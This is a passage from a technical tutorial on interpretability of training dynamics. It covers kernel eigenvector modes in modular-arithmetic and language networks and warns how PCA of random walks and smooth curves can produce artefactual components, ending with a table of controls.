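| Which training examples affected a prediction? | Log-odds for the prediction, loss for the training example | 1 |
| How do wrong answers gain or lose probability? | Log-probabilities | $C$ |
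| Which weight changes would alter the predictions most? | $2\sqrt{p_c}$ (Fisher) | $C$ |
| Did the relations between inputs change between checkpoints? | Class-centred logits, with the kernel rescaled | $C$ |

Computing $C$ gradients per input is impractical for a large vocabulary, but an analyst can estimate the Fisher modes by sampling a few labels for each input from the network's predictions and using the loss gradient for each sampled label as a separate row. This works best for inputs on which the network is uncertain. On A at checkpoint 3, 99.5% of draws would return the correct label, whose loss gradient is almost zero, so ten draws would include no wrong classes about 95% of the time.

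## Do the recovered modes match structure known to be in the network?

Modular addition is a useful test for function-space modes because researchers know how small networks solve it. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by $p$, as on a clock with $p$ hours. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm of a one-layer transformer trained with $p=113$. The network represents each number by sines and cosines at a few frequencies $k$, combines them with trigonometric identities, and gives each possible answer $c$ a logit of roughly

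$$z_c(a,b)\approx\sum_k\alpha_k\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k}{p}(a+b-c)\Big).$$

Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer, while at wrong answers the cosines partly cancel. With $p=29$ and only the frequency $k=1$, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.98. If we add $k=12$ with equal weight, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores 1.38.

Nanda and colleagues' network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and the formula explained 95% of the variance in its logits. Removing these frequencies reduced performance to chance, and removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it, so the network depends on these five to compute its answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicated the result for addition modulo 113.

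### Two blocks of eigenvectors

Lin computed the eNTK of a two-layer network trained to add two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 29. Each number enters as a one-hot vector of length 29, with a 1 in that number's position and 0 elsewhere. The network has 512 hidden units that square their inputs, and it was trained with squared error on 70% of the 841 possible pairs. Unlike the transformer, this kind of network uses all 14 possible frequencies. Each frequency has a sine and a cosine, so there are 28 waves in each of $a$, $b$, $a+b$ and $a-b$.

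After training, the eigenvalues of the single-class kernels, averaged over classes, formed two blocks of 56, each ending in a sharp drop. To compare a block with a family of waves, Lin added up the squared inner products between their orthonormal basis vectors. This sum reaches its maximum of 28 when the block contains the whole family. The first block scored 27.54 with the waves in $a$ and also contained those in $b$. The second scored 26.53 with the waves in $a+b$ and also contained those in $a-b$. Random vectors scored about 1.8, close to the $56\times28/841=1.9$ expected by chance.

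The difference waves are a by-product of squaring. A hidden unit that squares $\cos\omega a+\cos\omega b$ produces the term

$$2\cos\omega a\cos\omega b=\cos\omega(a+b)+\cos\omega(a-b).$$

The output layer combines the hidden units so that the difference terms cancel. The second block therefore recovers structure that is in the network but doesn't contribute to its answer.

### How much does the input grid supply?

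Lin found the first block before any training. We can see why by computing the average kernel of a very wide network with random Gaussian weights. Let $s$ be the inner product of two inputs, which counts the positions where the pairs agree. It is 2 for identical pairs, 1 if they share only $a$ or only $b$, and 0 otherwise. The first layer contributes a multiple of $s^2$ to this kernel, and the second contributes a constant plus a multiple of $s^2$. Over the complete grid of 841 pairs, the matrix with entries $s^2$ has only three distinct eigenvalues.

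| Pattern over pairs | Number of eigenvectors | Eigenvalue for $p=29$ |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | $2p+2=60$ |
| A function of $a$ plus a function of $b$, each averaging zero | 56 | $p+2=31$ |
| Everything else | 784 | 2 |

The block of 56 comes from the one-hot inputs and the complete grid, so the network doesn't need to learn anything to produce it.

The match is also not specific to Fourier waves. The 28 waves in $a$ span every function of $a$ that averages zero, so a block that contains them also contains any other such function, including whether $a$ is even or whether it is prime. The score of 27.54 shows that the block contains functions of $a$ alone, but not that the network represents them as waves.

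Because the 56 eigenvalues are equal at the start, individual eigenvectors are arbitrary, and a slightly uneven evaluation set can change them completely. If we keep only the part of the kernel that connects pairs with the same $a$, the eigenproblem reduces to $\pi_a v(a)=\lambda v(a)$, where $\pi_a$ is the total weight of the pairs containing $a$. When the weights are equal, every pattern solves this, including waves, but when they all differ, each eigenvector is non-zero at only one value of $a$. Analysts should therefore compare whole blocks, not single eigenvectors, with known features, as Lin did.

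Lin suggests that one could perhaps have predicted the network's use of Fourier features from its initial kernel. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) give a reason to doubt this in *Why Do You Grok?*, which studies the same architecture. Early training treats every relabelling of the numbers alike, but addition modulo 29 has much less symmetry, since its structure is preserved when all the numbers shift by the same amount but not when they are shuffled. The initial kernel would also be the same for multiplication, or for any other task on the same grid. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that a kernel method that treats all relabellings alike can't generalise on modular addition unless it trains on at least a constant fraction of all possible examples. In their experiments, the eNTK hardly changed until the network had fitted its training data, and then changed a great deal.

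The block of sum and difference waves is better evidence of learning. Before training, these waves belong to a set of 784 patterns that share one eigenvalue, so nothing distinguishes them from the others. Training raises the eigenvalues of 56 of the 784 above the rest. Lin's network grokked, meaning it suddenly generalised well after it had fitted the training pairs. The overlap with the sum waves started small and rose fastest around the time this change began. Runs with $p$ equal to 19, 23 and 31 also produced two blocks of the expected sizes.

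### Frequencies that differ between runs

A transformer gives a stricter test because it uses only a few frequencies, which depend on the random seed. The input grid is the same for every seed, so it can't determine which frequencies appear. Lin trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 29 with cross-entropy loss, and in the main run the model used frequencies 1 and 12. Lin computed a separate kernel for each layer so that the largest ones didn't dominate.

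| Weights in the kernel | First five eigenvectors | Next four eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| Attention values and outputs | Waves in $a$ and $b$, 3.86 | |
| MLP input | Waves in $a$ and $b$, 3.89 | |
| MLP output | Waves in $a$ and $b$, 3.90 | Waves in $a+b$, 3.94 |
| Unembedding | Waves in $a+b$, 3.97 | Waves in $a$ and $b$, 3.92 |

The maximum is 4 because each of the two frequencies has a sine and a cosine. "Waves in $a$ and $b$" means sums such as $\cos\omega a+\cos\omega b$. The fifth eigenvector in the first group appears to account for a constant pattern. The random control scored between 0.10 and 0.16. These matches are much more specific than those for the first network because only two of 14 frequencies count.

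Lin examined five eigenvectors because the number of frequencies was already known. Someone without that knowledge would have to choose a cut-off from gaps between the eigenvalues, which is harder.

Results from four more seeds were weaker when the network had learned the task less well:

| Test accuracy | Frequencies used | Attention overlap, share of maximum | Unembedding overlap, share of maximum |
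|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 93% | 99% |
| 96.9% | 4 | 83% | 80% |
| 91.9% | 3 | 78% | 71% |
| 67.0% | 4 | 63% | 55% |

We would expect this if the modes reflect how much of the algorithm a network has learned. But there are only four runs, and the networks with lower accuracy also used more frequencies, so there was more to recover.

Some of these kernels contain no more information than the network's activations. The unembedding kernel is the inner product of final hidden states, as the section on many outputs showed, so its eigenvectors are the uncentred principal components of those states. In a one-layer transformer, the MLP output kernel likewise gives the principal components of the hidden MLP activations. For these two layers, the experiment shows only that the activations contain the right waves, which Nanda and colleagues had already found in their network. The kernels for the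 attention weights and the MLP input are a better test of whether gradients help.

### Grammar in a language model

For ordinary text nobody has an exact account of the algorithm, so Lin used grammatical labels as the known structure. For Gemma-3-270M, Lin sampled 1,024 windows of 64 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with 128 windows for each of eight parts of speech. In every window, the actual next word and the model's prediction both had the required part of speech. A tagging program also labelled six other features of the predicted word, such as past tense and plural number.

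Lin took 25 eigenvectors from the MLP output weights of each of the 18 layers, giving 450 candidates. For each feature, Lin used half of the windows to choose a candidate and the other half to score it, because the best of 450 random patterns would look better than chance on the windows used to select it. The score is the probability that a random window with the feature ranks above a random window without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

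The kernel modes scored higher than PCA of the model's activations on 13 of 14 features, by 0.034 on average. For example, they scored 0.994 against 0.964 on nouns and 0.799 against 0.718 on plural words. The exception was third-person words, where PCA scored 0.859 against 0.841. Lin repeated the experiment with three new draws of windows, and the kernel modes scored higher on 14 of 14, 11 of 14 and 11 of 13 features. The advantage is fairly consistent across samples, but the features overlap, so these are not 55 independent tests.

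It is less clear whether the MLP output kernel's advantage over PCA comes from its gradients or from its use of different activations. The PCA baseline used only the residual stream, the running vector to which each transformer layer adds its output. The kernel combines gradients with the MLP's hidden activations. Running PCA on those hidden activations would show which made the difference.

### What balanced sampling contributes

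Lin sampled the text by the same eight categories that the modes had to recover. If a category makes up 2% of ordinary text, balancing the sample raises its share to 12.5% and the variance of its yes-or-no label from 0.020 to 0.109, so the category is more likely to appear among the first 25 directions.

PCA used the same windows, so balancing alone doesn't explain why the kernel modes did better. But balancing probably raises the scores of both methods, and the three new draws don't test this because they were all balanced the same way. A sample with natural proportions would show how many grammatical modes remain near the top.

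The sample also leaves out next words from other categories, such as adjectives and prepositions. Separating nouns from adjectives is one of the harder distinctions, since either can follow "the", but the noun score of 0.994 doesn't measure it. Selecting windows where the model predicted the right part of speech makes the task even easier.

High scores on the finer features don't always indicate a separate mode. If 77 of the 128 verbs were in the past tense, a mode that separated verbs perfectly from everything else but didn't distinguish tenses would score 0.973 on past tense, because most windows without a past-tense verb contain no verb. Lin's best mode scored 0.957, so it may be a verb mode. This can't explain the score of 0.9995 for infinitives. Lin excluded features that covered more than 90% of a part of speech and rarely occurred outside it, so a pure verb mode could reach at most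 about 0.993.

The infinitive mode could respond to the expected verb, to the words just before it, or to both. In 15 of the 20 windows that Lin prints for one such mode, the text ends in "to", and the others end in "can", "didn't" or "didn't even". Windows that end in "to" before a noun, as in "went to school", would help distinguish these possibilities, but the balanced sample wasn't designed to include them.

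### Reading weight updates through the inputs

Xu starts from the directions in which the weights moved and asks which inputs they affect. The networks are two-layer transformers trained on arithmetic modulo 97. At a given point in training, Xu takes the last 20 updates to the attention weights and computes their leading singular vectors $v_k$, which are the directions of greatest movement. A small shift of the weights along $v_k$ changes the residual stream for the input pair $(a,b)$ by a vector $\Delta h_k(a,b)$. Xu records its squared length,

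$$f_k(a,b)=\lVert\Delta h_k(a,b)\rVert^2,$$

averages it over all pairs with the same answer, and measures what share of the variation lies at the strongest frequency.

This construction is related to a kernel eigenvector. If $J$ contains the derivatives of the recorded outputs and $v$ is one of its right singular vectors, then $Jv$ is an eigenvector of $JJ^\top$. Xu instead takes $v$ from the recent updates, records hidden states rather than logits, and squares the result.

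| Task | Concentration in the three leading directions | Strongest frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.33, 0.16 and 0.40 | 26, 26 and 25 |
| Multiplication, ordinary order | At most 0.11 | 5, 19 and 38 |
| Multiplication, discrete-log order | Up to 0.32 | 29 for all three |
| Subtraction | About 0.16 | 16, 6 and 32 |
| $a^2+b^2$ | About 0.10 to 0.15 | None dominant |

Xu compares these values with a baseline of 0.021, the share each frequency would have if all were equal. But the concentration is defined as the largest of 48 shares, and even random noise has a largest share. For independent noise, its expected value is

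$$\frac{1}{48}\Big(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{48}\Big)=0.093 .$$

The values of 0.40 and 0.32 are far above this, but those for $a^2+b^2$ are close to it, so they give little evidence of any wave. A direction outside the leading group also reached 0.18, more than the second leading direction. Averaged over directions, the leading group's responses were still more concentrated, at 0.29 against 0.18. Xu regards such comparisons as stronger evidence than the absolute values, and doesn't claim that the responses are pure waves.

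For subtraction, the leading directions were no more concentrated than the others, and Xu reports this as a negative result. For $a^2+b^2$, Xu found no dominant frequency with any of five ways of arranging the inputs. Since $a^2+b^2=(a+b)^2-2ab$, Xu tried to predict $\Delta h_k$ from waves for addition, waves for multiplication, and products of the two. Including the products raised the explained variance from about 0.04 to 0.16.

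Xu takes this as a sign that the network combines addition and multiplication, and says the products help specifically on this task. The printed ranges don't support the claim that the benefit is specific to this task, because adding the products also raised the explained variance by about 0.1 on the addition and multiplication tasks. A larger set of predictors can fit more variation in any task, so a fair comparison would use inputs left out of the fit.

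The frequencies also need to be compared within one network, by checking whether 25 and 26 appear in the embedding of the network whose updates produced them. Xu cites Nanda and colleagues for frequency 25 in addition modulo 97, and treats the agreement as evidence that the update directions and the trained network share a frequency. But Nanda and colleagues' main network did addition modulo 113 and used other frequencies, and Lin's transformers used different frequencies for different seeds.

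### Putting the inputs in the right order

The result for multiplication depends on how the analyst orders the numbers. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which include every number except 0. The exponent that gives a number is its discrete logarithm, so 2 has logarithm 2 and 6 has logarithm 3. The product of 2 and 6 is 12, or 5 modulo 7, and 5 has logarithm 2 + 3 = 5. Multiplying numbers is the same as adding their logarithms, so a network can reuse the method for addition.

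Putting the group averages in discrete-log order raised the concentration for Xu's first leading direction from 0.054 to 0.32. Pairs with the same product also have the same sum of logarithms, so the reordering leaves the groups and their averages unchanged, apart from the pairs containing 0, which has no logarithm. The same reordering reduced the concentration for addition to between 0.2 and 0.3 times its original value, so it doesn't make every pattern look like a wave.

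A network's weights provide independent evidence. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a one-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 113. In ordinary order, the embedding had no dominant frequency, and none of the 512 MLP neurons had more than 85% of its energy at a single frequency. In discrete-log order, the embedding had four dominant frequencies, and 496 neurons passed this threshold. About 80% of seeds gave the same kind of result. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) had found a few dominant frequencies for addition, but a bias towards either sines or cosines for multiplication. Nguyen attributes the apparent lack of dominant frequencies for multiplication to ordinary order.

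Unlike reweighting inputs, reordering them moves the entries of an eigenvector or principal component without changing their values, so it affects only how easily we recognise the pattern. It can still mislead, because sorting inputs by their value in a component turns even a random component into a smooth curve. Ordering by discrete logarithm is more convincing because the task determines the logarithm in advance. Choosing a different base, such as 5 instead of 3 modulo 7, only renumbers the frequencies and leaves the concentration unchanged.

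### What squaring does to a response

The squared length in Xu's measure can hide the frequency of the underlying response. Suppose a weight change moves the hidden state along one fixed direction by $\cos\omega s$, where $s$ is the answer. Squaring gives

$$\cos^2\omega s=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos2\omega s .$$

The frequency doubles and the sign disappears. With eight possible answers and a frequency of 1, the responses and their squares are:

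| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Squared | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The weight change moves the hidden state in opposite directions for answers 0 and 4, but the squared response is the same for both.

Modulo 97, doubled frequencies also wrap around. A squared response at frequency 26 could come from a wave at frequency 13, and one at 25 could come from a wave at 36, since $97-2\times36=25$. The neighbouring peaks at 25 and 26 in Xu's addition results could therefore come from frequencies that aren't neighbours.

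Doubling doesn't always occur. If the response also has a constant part $m$ in the same direction, then

$$(m+\cos\omega s)^2=m^2+\tfrac12+2m\cos\omega s+\tfrac12\cos2\omega s ,$$

and the original frequency dominates once $m$ is larger than 0.25. Two waves in the same direction also create peaks at the sum and the difference of their frequencies. The multiplication peak at 29 can't come from doubling a single wave, because discrete logarithms modulo 97 repeat with period 96, and doubling a frequency with an even period always gives an even number. It could come from a wave at 29 with a constant part, or from two waves at, for example, 10 and 19.

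The measure can also fail to detect waves in a response. If the hidden state changes by $\cos\omega s$ in one direction and $\sin\omega s$ in a perpendicular one, the change traces a circle as $s$ varies, and its squared length is $\cos^2\omega s+\sin^2\omega s=1$ for every answer. Networks that add by rotation could well respond in this way, so a low concentration, as for subtraction, doesn't show that the response contains no waves.

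Applying the Fourier transform to each entry of $\Delta h_k$ before summing the squared amplitudes over entries fixes this. It keeps the original frequencies and captures the circle's full strength. Xu took a step toward this for addition, finding that the leading principal component of $\Delta h_1$ had a concentration of 0.67 at frequency 26. If Xu computed this from the signed scores, then 26 is the actual frequency for that direction and not a result of doubling.

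### From a match to a cause

Lin describes the results as correlational, since none of the experiments tests how changing a mode affects the network's behaviour. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues' experiments provide some of the missing causal evidence. They show that networks of this type depend on their key frequencies, so a mode at those frequencies matches something the network uses. There is no comparable evidence for the grammatical modes. A direction can identify infinitives accurately even if the network never uses it to choose the next word.

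*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (Xu, 2026) tried such interventions on a network that predicts the nesting depth at each position in a string of brackets. After grokking, a small movement along the leading update direction hardly changed the predictions (KL divergence of at most about 0.00005). But removing the parts of the attention weights along the two leading directions lowered accuracy by 0.58, while removing random directions had no measurable effect.

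Xu concludes that the network depends on the direction itself but not on small movements along it. A simpler explanation may be that removing the direction deletes a substantial part of the weights. At grokking, weight decay accounted for about 95% of the movement along the leading direction. Weight decay shrinks the weights in proportion to their size, so the weights probably have a large component along this direction. They have almost none along a random direction in such a large space. A fairer control would change the weights by the same amount in random directions.

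The squared responses in this network were also highly regular across 13 depths, with a concentration of 0.87 at the lowest frequency. But a response that rose linearly with depth would reach 0.62, and directions outside the leading group had the same pattern. On a second task, translating short commands into actions, the leading direction carried almost no information about the function being computed.

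For an eNTK mode, an intervention on the original inputs would prove little. If $u$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, a weight change of $\eta J^\top u$ changes the outputs by

$$\eta JJ^\top u=\eta\lambda u ,$$

so the mode appears in the outputs by construction. New inputs make the test informative. With Gemma, one could change the weights along the infinitive mode and then measure the next-word probabilities in unfamiliar sentences. If the mode concerns infinitives, the change should affect verbs after "can" as well as after "to", and have less effect on the nouns that follow "went to".

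## How can a real mode be told from an artefact of the method?

PCA of a random walk in many dimensions gives a few strong components with smooth, regular score curves, even though each step goes in a new random direction and nothing is learned. A network's outputs also change gradually from one checkpoint to the next, so such components alone are weak evidence of what the network learned.

### Why a random walk has tidy components

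In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular. A random walk with two steps of length 1 therefore passes through three points that we can write as (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). PCA of these points gives a first component that explains 75% of the variance, with scores of −0.71, 0 and 0.71, and a second that explains 25%, with scores of −0.24, 0.47 and −0.24. Over the course of the walk, scores on the first component rise steadily, while scores on the second rise and then fall.

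The network in the first section that learned one half of its data and then the other had the same shares, 75% and 25%. Its checkpoints are the same distances apart as the three points of the walk, so PCA can't distinguish the two cases.

In a longer walk, the inner product between two positions is the number of steps they have in common. The matrix $FF^\top$ therefore depends on when each position occurred but not on the directions of the steps. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that for a long walk of $n$ steps, component $k$ has scores proportional to $\cos(\pi kt/n)$ at step $t$ and explains a share of the variance equal to

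$$\rho_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

The first principal component explains 61% of a high-dimensional random walk's variance, the second 15% and the third 7%, and the first twelve together explain about 95%. A plot of the second component against the first is a parabola, because $\cos2\theta=2\cos^2\theta-1$. Other pairs of components trace Lissajous curves, the curves produced by plotting two oscillations of different frequencies against each other. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched these predictions. The result holds for any distribution of steps with zero mean and finite variance, if the steps spread over many more directions than there are steps.

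The same formula also describes some genuine learning. Suppose a network learns 100 equal groups of inputs one after another, and the loss on each group drops from 1 to 0 between two checkpoints. Each drop changes a different set of columns, so the steps are perpendicular, and the first component again explains 61% of the variance. So when the variance shares and score curves match those of a random walk, we can't tell from them whether the network learned anything.

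### Oscillations from smooth curves

Smoothness can produce such patterns without any random steps. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) shows this for signals that vary smoothly over time or space and for signals that occur at slightly different times. A commentary, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), compares PCA of smooth signals to a filter that keeps low frequencies. Many data sets have similar low-frequency content, so their components can look alike even when their causes differ.

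A delay between two inputs is enough to create a misleading component. Suppose the loss on input A is 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 over six checkpoints, and the loss on input B follows the same curve one checkpoint later (1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0). The first component is their common fall and explains 93% of the variance. The second is the difference between the two losses. Its score is the same at every checkpoint except the third and fourth, so it looks like a process that starts and then stops. The component reflects a real delay, but neither loss changes and then returns to its earlier value.

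The appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains the general case for brain recordings. If each neuron follows the same signal $z(t)$ with a small delay or advance $\tau$, then

$$z(t+\tau)\approx z(t)+\tau z'(t),$$

so PCA finds a second component shaped like the signal's rate of change. Larger shifts add further derivatives. In a training run, inputs that a network learns by the same process at slightly different times can likewise produce several components.

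### From weights to outputs

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein applied PCA to the weights of two image classifiers, not their outputs, and compared the results with their formula. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the variance shares were close to those of a random walk, except that the first component was larger, especially near the end of training. They interpret this as a walk with drift, in which the random steps have a consistent average direction. In a long walk of this kind, the first component follows the drift, and the others behave as they would without it. For a linear model trained on CIFAR-10, the variance shares at first fell more steeply from one component to the next than those of a random walk. By the middle of training, they had flattened and looked more like those of a walk with a constant pull towards one point.

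PCA uses only inner products between rows, so the formula also applies to outputs if successive changes in the outputs are nearly perpendicular. This condition is harder to meet. A small weight change $\delta$ changes the outputs by about $J\delta$, so weight steps that are equally random in every direction give output steps whose covariance is proportional to the eNTK, $JJ^\top$. Mao and colleagues use the same relation for the random starting weights of linear models. The effective number of output directions is roughly

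$$\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the kernel's eigenvalues. If these fall as $e^{-0.5(i-1)}$, the effective number is only about 4, and the cosine between two random output steps is typically about 0.5 in size. The shares of 61% and 15% then no longer apply. In the extreme case where the outputs can move along only one line, the first component explains everything.

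Weights can also change while the outputs stay nearly fixed. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes 600-step walks along directions in which the loss is almost flat, with a rule that rejects any step taking the loss above a ceiling. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) uses random walks among the solutions of a linear network to measure how much its hidden activations drift. PCA of the weights from such walks could show regular curves even though the network kept solving the task in the same way.

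Kishino and colleagues found that late in training, Pythia's weights spread out much as a random walk does, but its log-likelihood vectors did not. A free random walk is therefore a poor model of these outputs. A random walk with a pull towards one point is a better model, because its distance from that point stops growing. If the pull removes 1% of the distance at each step, the distance levels off at about seven step lengths.

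### Close eigenvalues and principal angles

Even a real mode can look different in two samples of inputs. Suppose that with unlimited inputs, two patterns would have eigenvalues of 1.05 and 0.95 and no connection between them. We split the evaluation set in half, and sampling error adds 0.05 to the off-diagonal entries in one half and −0.05 in the other:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.05&0.05\\0.05&0.95\end{pmatrix},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1.05&-0.05\\-0.05&0.95\end{pmatrix}.$$

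The first eigenvectors of the two halves are (0.92, 0.38) and (0.92, −0.38). An analyst would therefore report that the two patterns change together or in opposite directions, depending on which half they had.

Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a limit on this rotation. If $\Sigma$ is the true matrix and $\hat\Sigma$ the estimate, the angle $\theta$ between their $j$-th eigenvectors satisfies

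$$\sin\theta\le\frac{2\lVert\hat\Sigma-\Sigma\rVert}{\min(\lambda_{j-1}-\lambda_j,\ \lambda_j-\lambda_{j+1})},$$

where the norm is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the error, and the denominator is the distance to the nearest other eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. For the first eigenvalue, only the gap below it counts. Here the error is 0.05 and the gap is 0.1, so the bound is 1, which rules out nothing. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) gives a newer bound that works with smaller gaps if the error is unrelated to the matrix.

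The plane that contains both eigenvectors is much more stable, since only the gap between their eigenvalues and the remaining ones matters. If the third eigenvalue is 0.2, that gap is 0.75, and Yu and colleagues' version for subspaces limits the tilt of the plane to about 11 degrees. In this example the error acts only within the plane, so the plane doesn't tilt.

Principal angles measure the difference between two subspaces. Let $V$ and $\hat V$ each have $d$ perpendicular unit vectors as columns. The singular values of $V^\top\hat V$ are the cosines of the principal angles. The first eigenvectors of the two halves are 45 degrees apart, but both principal angles between the planes are zero. The result depends only on the subspaces, not on the vectors chosen to describe them, as *Polynomial Time and Sample Complexity for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2017) shows with the identity

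$$\lVert\hat V\hat V^\top-VV^\top\rVert_F^2=2\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sin^2\theta_i .$$

The number of dimensions to compare should be set by a clear gap between eigenvalues. With eigenvalues of 1.05, 0.95 and 0.2, it makes sense to compare the planes spanned by the first two eigenvectors, not single vectors.

### Controls for a suspected mode

No single test covers all these problems, and some failures only narrow what a mode can mean.

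| Control | Reason for it | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Split the evaluation set and compare subspaces | A few inputs can determine a component | The sample is too small, or the mode comes from a few unusual inputs |
| Change the weights of groups of inputs | Larger groups contribute more variance | The mode depends on the mixture of inputs |
| Repeat with class-centred logits, probabilities and losses | Each counts different changes in the predictions | The mode concerns a change that only some of them register |
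| For trajectory PCA, simulate random walks with matched steps | Smooth paths have tidy components | The curves and variance shares are not evidence of distinct learned stages |
| For kernels, repeat with untrained networks | Inputs and architecture produce patterns before training | Training did not create the mode |
| Change the checkpoint spacing | PCA counts each checkpoint equally | The mode depends on how time is measured |
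| Compare with an independent measurement | Curves from the same table share its artefacts | The interpretation has no outside support |
| Intervene | A match does not establish a cause | The mode may be a by-product |

The first control should put each whole document in one half or the other, then compare the subspaces of the two halves' score curves. A random walk also passes this test easily, because any two sets of its columns give nearly the same cosines. Agreement between the halves therefore shows that the sample is large enough, but not that the network learned the mode.

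Training the network again from another random seed helps to tell a real mode from an artefact. Both runs use the same inputs, so the analyst can compare their loadings. If the runs were independent random walks in many dimensions, the loadings would mostly be unrelated. If the outputs can vary in only a few directions, some overlap will occur by chance, and simulated walks can show how much. The analyst can also compare a kernel's eigenvectors between two halves of the evaluation set. The halves contain different inputs, so the analyst first has to use the Nyström formula to extend both sets of eigenvectors to a common third set of inputs.

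For the second control, the analyst can recombine the stored matrices $G_g$ with different weights. If a component disappears when code falls from half of the total weight to a tenth, it may still be a real change in how the network handles code, but it is not the main mode of the whole run.

### When representations disagree

A component that appears in raw logits but not in class-centred logits reflects an offset that softmax ignores, so it is an artefact if the question is about predictions. Other differences between representations can reflect real changes in the network. A component that is strong in the centred logits but weak in the losses can show that the network kept increasing its confidence after it had learned an input. In the toy run, for example, the correct-class logit on input A doubled from 3 to 6, but the loss on A hardly fell. A component that appears in the full log-probabilities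 but not in the losses can show that probability moved between tokens that didn't come next.

Keeping only the modes that appear in every representation would therefore be a mistake, because it would discard changes in wrong answers, which barely affect losses, and changes in confidence, which barely affect probabilities. However, the interpretation of a mode must be consistent across representations. For example, if an analyst says that a component reflects better predictions on code, the losses on code should fall when its score changes.

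### Random walks with matched steps

Random walks built from the run's own steps provide a comparison for trajectory PCA. Each step is the change in the recorded outputs between two neighbouring checkpoints, multiplied by 1 or −1 at random. The steps are added up in order, and PCA is run on the resulting path. Repeating this perhaps 1,000 times gives a range of variance shares and turning points to compare with the real run. The simulated walks keep each step's size and place in training, and the tendency of some outputs to vary more than others. The calculation needs only the stored matrix $FF^\top$.

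In the toy run, reversing the second step lowers the first component's share from 97.1% to 80.0% for the logits, and from 79.3% to 72.0% for the losses. The logits' share falls further because their two steps point in similar directions and partly cancel when one is reversed, whereas the two loss steps are nearly perpendicular. Three checkpoints are far too few for a test, so this example only illustrates what the test measures.

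Most successful runs will exceed these walks on the first component, because training moves the outputs towards the correct labels. For later components, a stricter test is to shuffle the order of the run's steps without changing their signs. This keeps the start and end of the run but removes any stages in between. Only steps of similar length should be swapped, or the shuffled run will also lose the slowing that is common late in training. The test would not detect the real learning in the network that learned 100 groups in turn, because that run would look the same as its shuffled versions.

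Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, report component counts that are hard to interpret without such a comparison, although their paths consist of input vectors, not network outputs. They optimised one vector until a language model with fixed weights could reproduce a text from it, and extended the text token by token. In spaces of 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions, 30 to 100 principal components explained 99% of the variance of such a path. By the formula above, a long random walk with equal steps also needs only about 60.

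The paths needed about 31 components on average for Gemma-3-4B and 83 for Llama-3.1-8B, so some needed fewer than a random walk with equal steps and others needed more. That walk is only a rough reference, because a random walk needs fewer components when a few of its steps are much longer than the rest. Only a comparison with random walks that have the same step sizes as the real paths could show whether those paths have extra structure.

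*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) compares principal components of the weights with random subspaces of the same dimension. That baseline is too easy to beat for score curves. Two random subspaces hardly overlap, so even the curves of two unrelated random walks, which are almost the same, would beat it.

### Untrained networks, spacing and outside evidence

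A kernel from one checkpoint should be compared with kernels from several untrained networks that have the same architecture, evaluation set and class reduction. A random walk isn't a suitable comparison because a single checkpoint has no path. In Lin's first modular-addition network, only one of the two blocks of modes was present before training. Symmetry in the inputs often produces modes that exist before training. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) shows that when the statistics of a physical system are the same at every position on a grid, its principal components are tied to Fourier waves. A mode that precedes training can still matter, because the initial kernel determines which errors fall first.

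Carroll and colleagues' components changed when they used evenly spaced checkpoints, so a description of those components has to include the time scale. The evidence for the components' turning points is stronger. Carroll and colleagues treat the turn in the second component as meaningful only because it agrees with the loss on new tasks. The two agree for the models with 16, 64 and 128 training tasks. For the models with 16 and 128 tasks, the loss reached its minimum at steps 2,570 and 14,700 respectively.

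Such agreement across several models is stronger evidence than a correlation within one run. The first component's close match with the loss is less convincing, because any two curves that mostly move in one direction will correlate. Economists face the same problem with slowly changing series. Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2020) warn in *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence* that applying PCA to many such series at once can produce false relationships.

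An intervention should change the proposed cause and as little else as possible. Suppose a component seems to reflect learning to continue repeated phrases. One could train a second network on the same amount of text with most repetitions removed, and record its outputs on the original evaluation set. If the component appears just as early and just as strongly, the explanation is probably wrong. Olsson and colleagues intervened in the opposite direction, changing the architecture to make induction heads easier to form.
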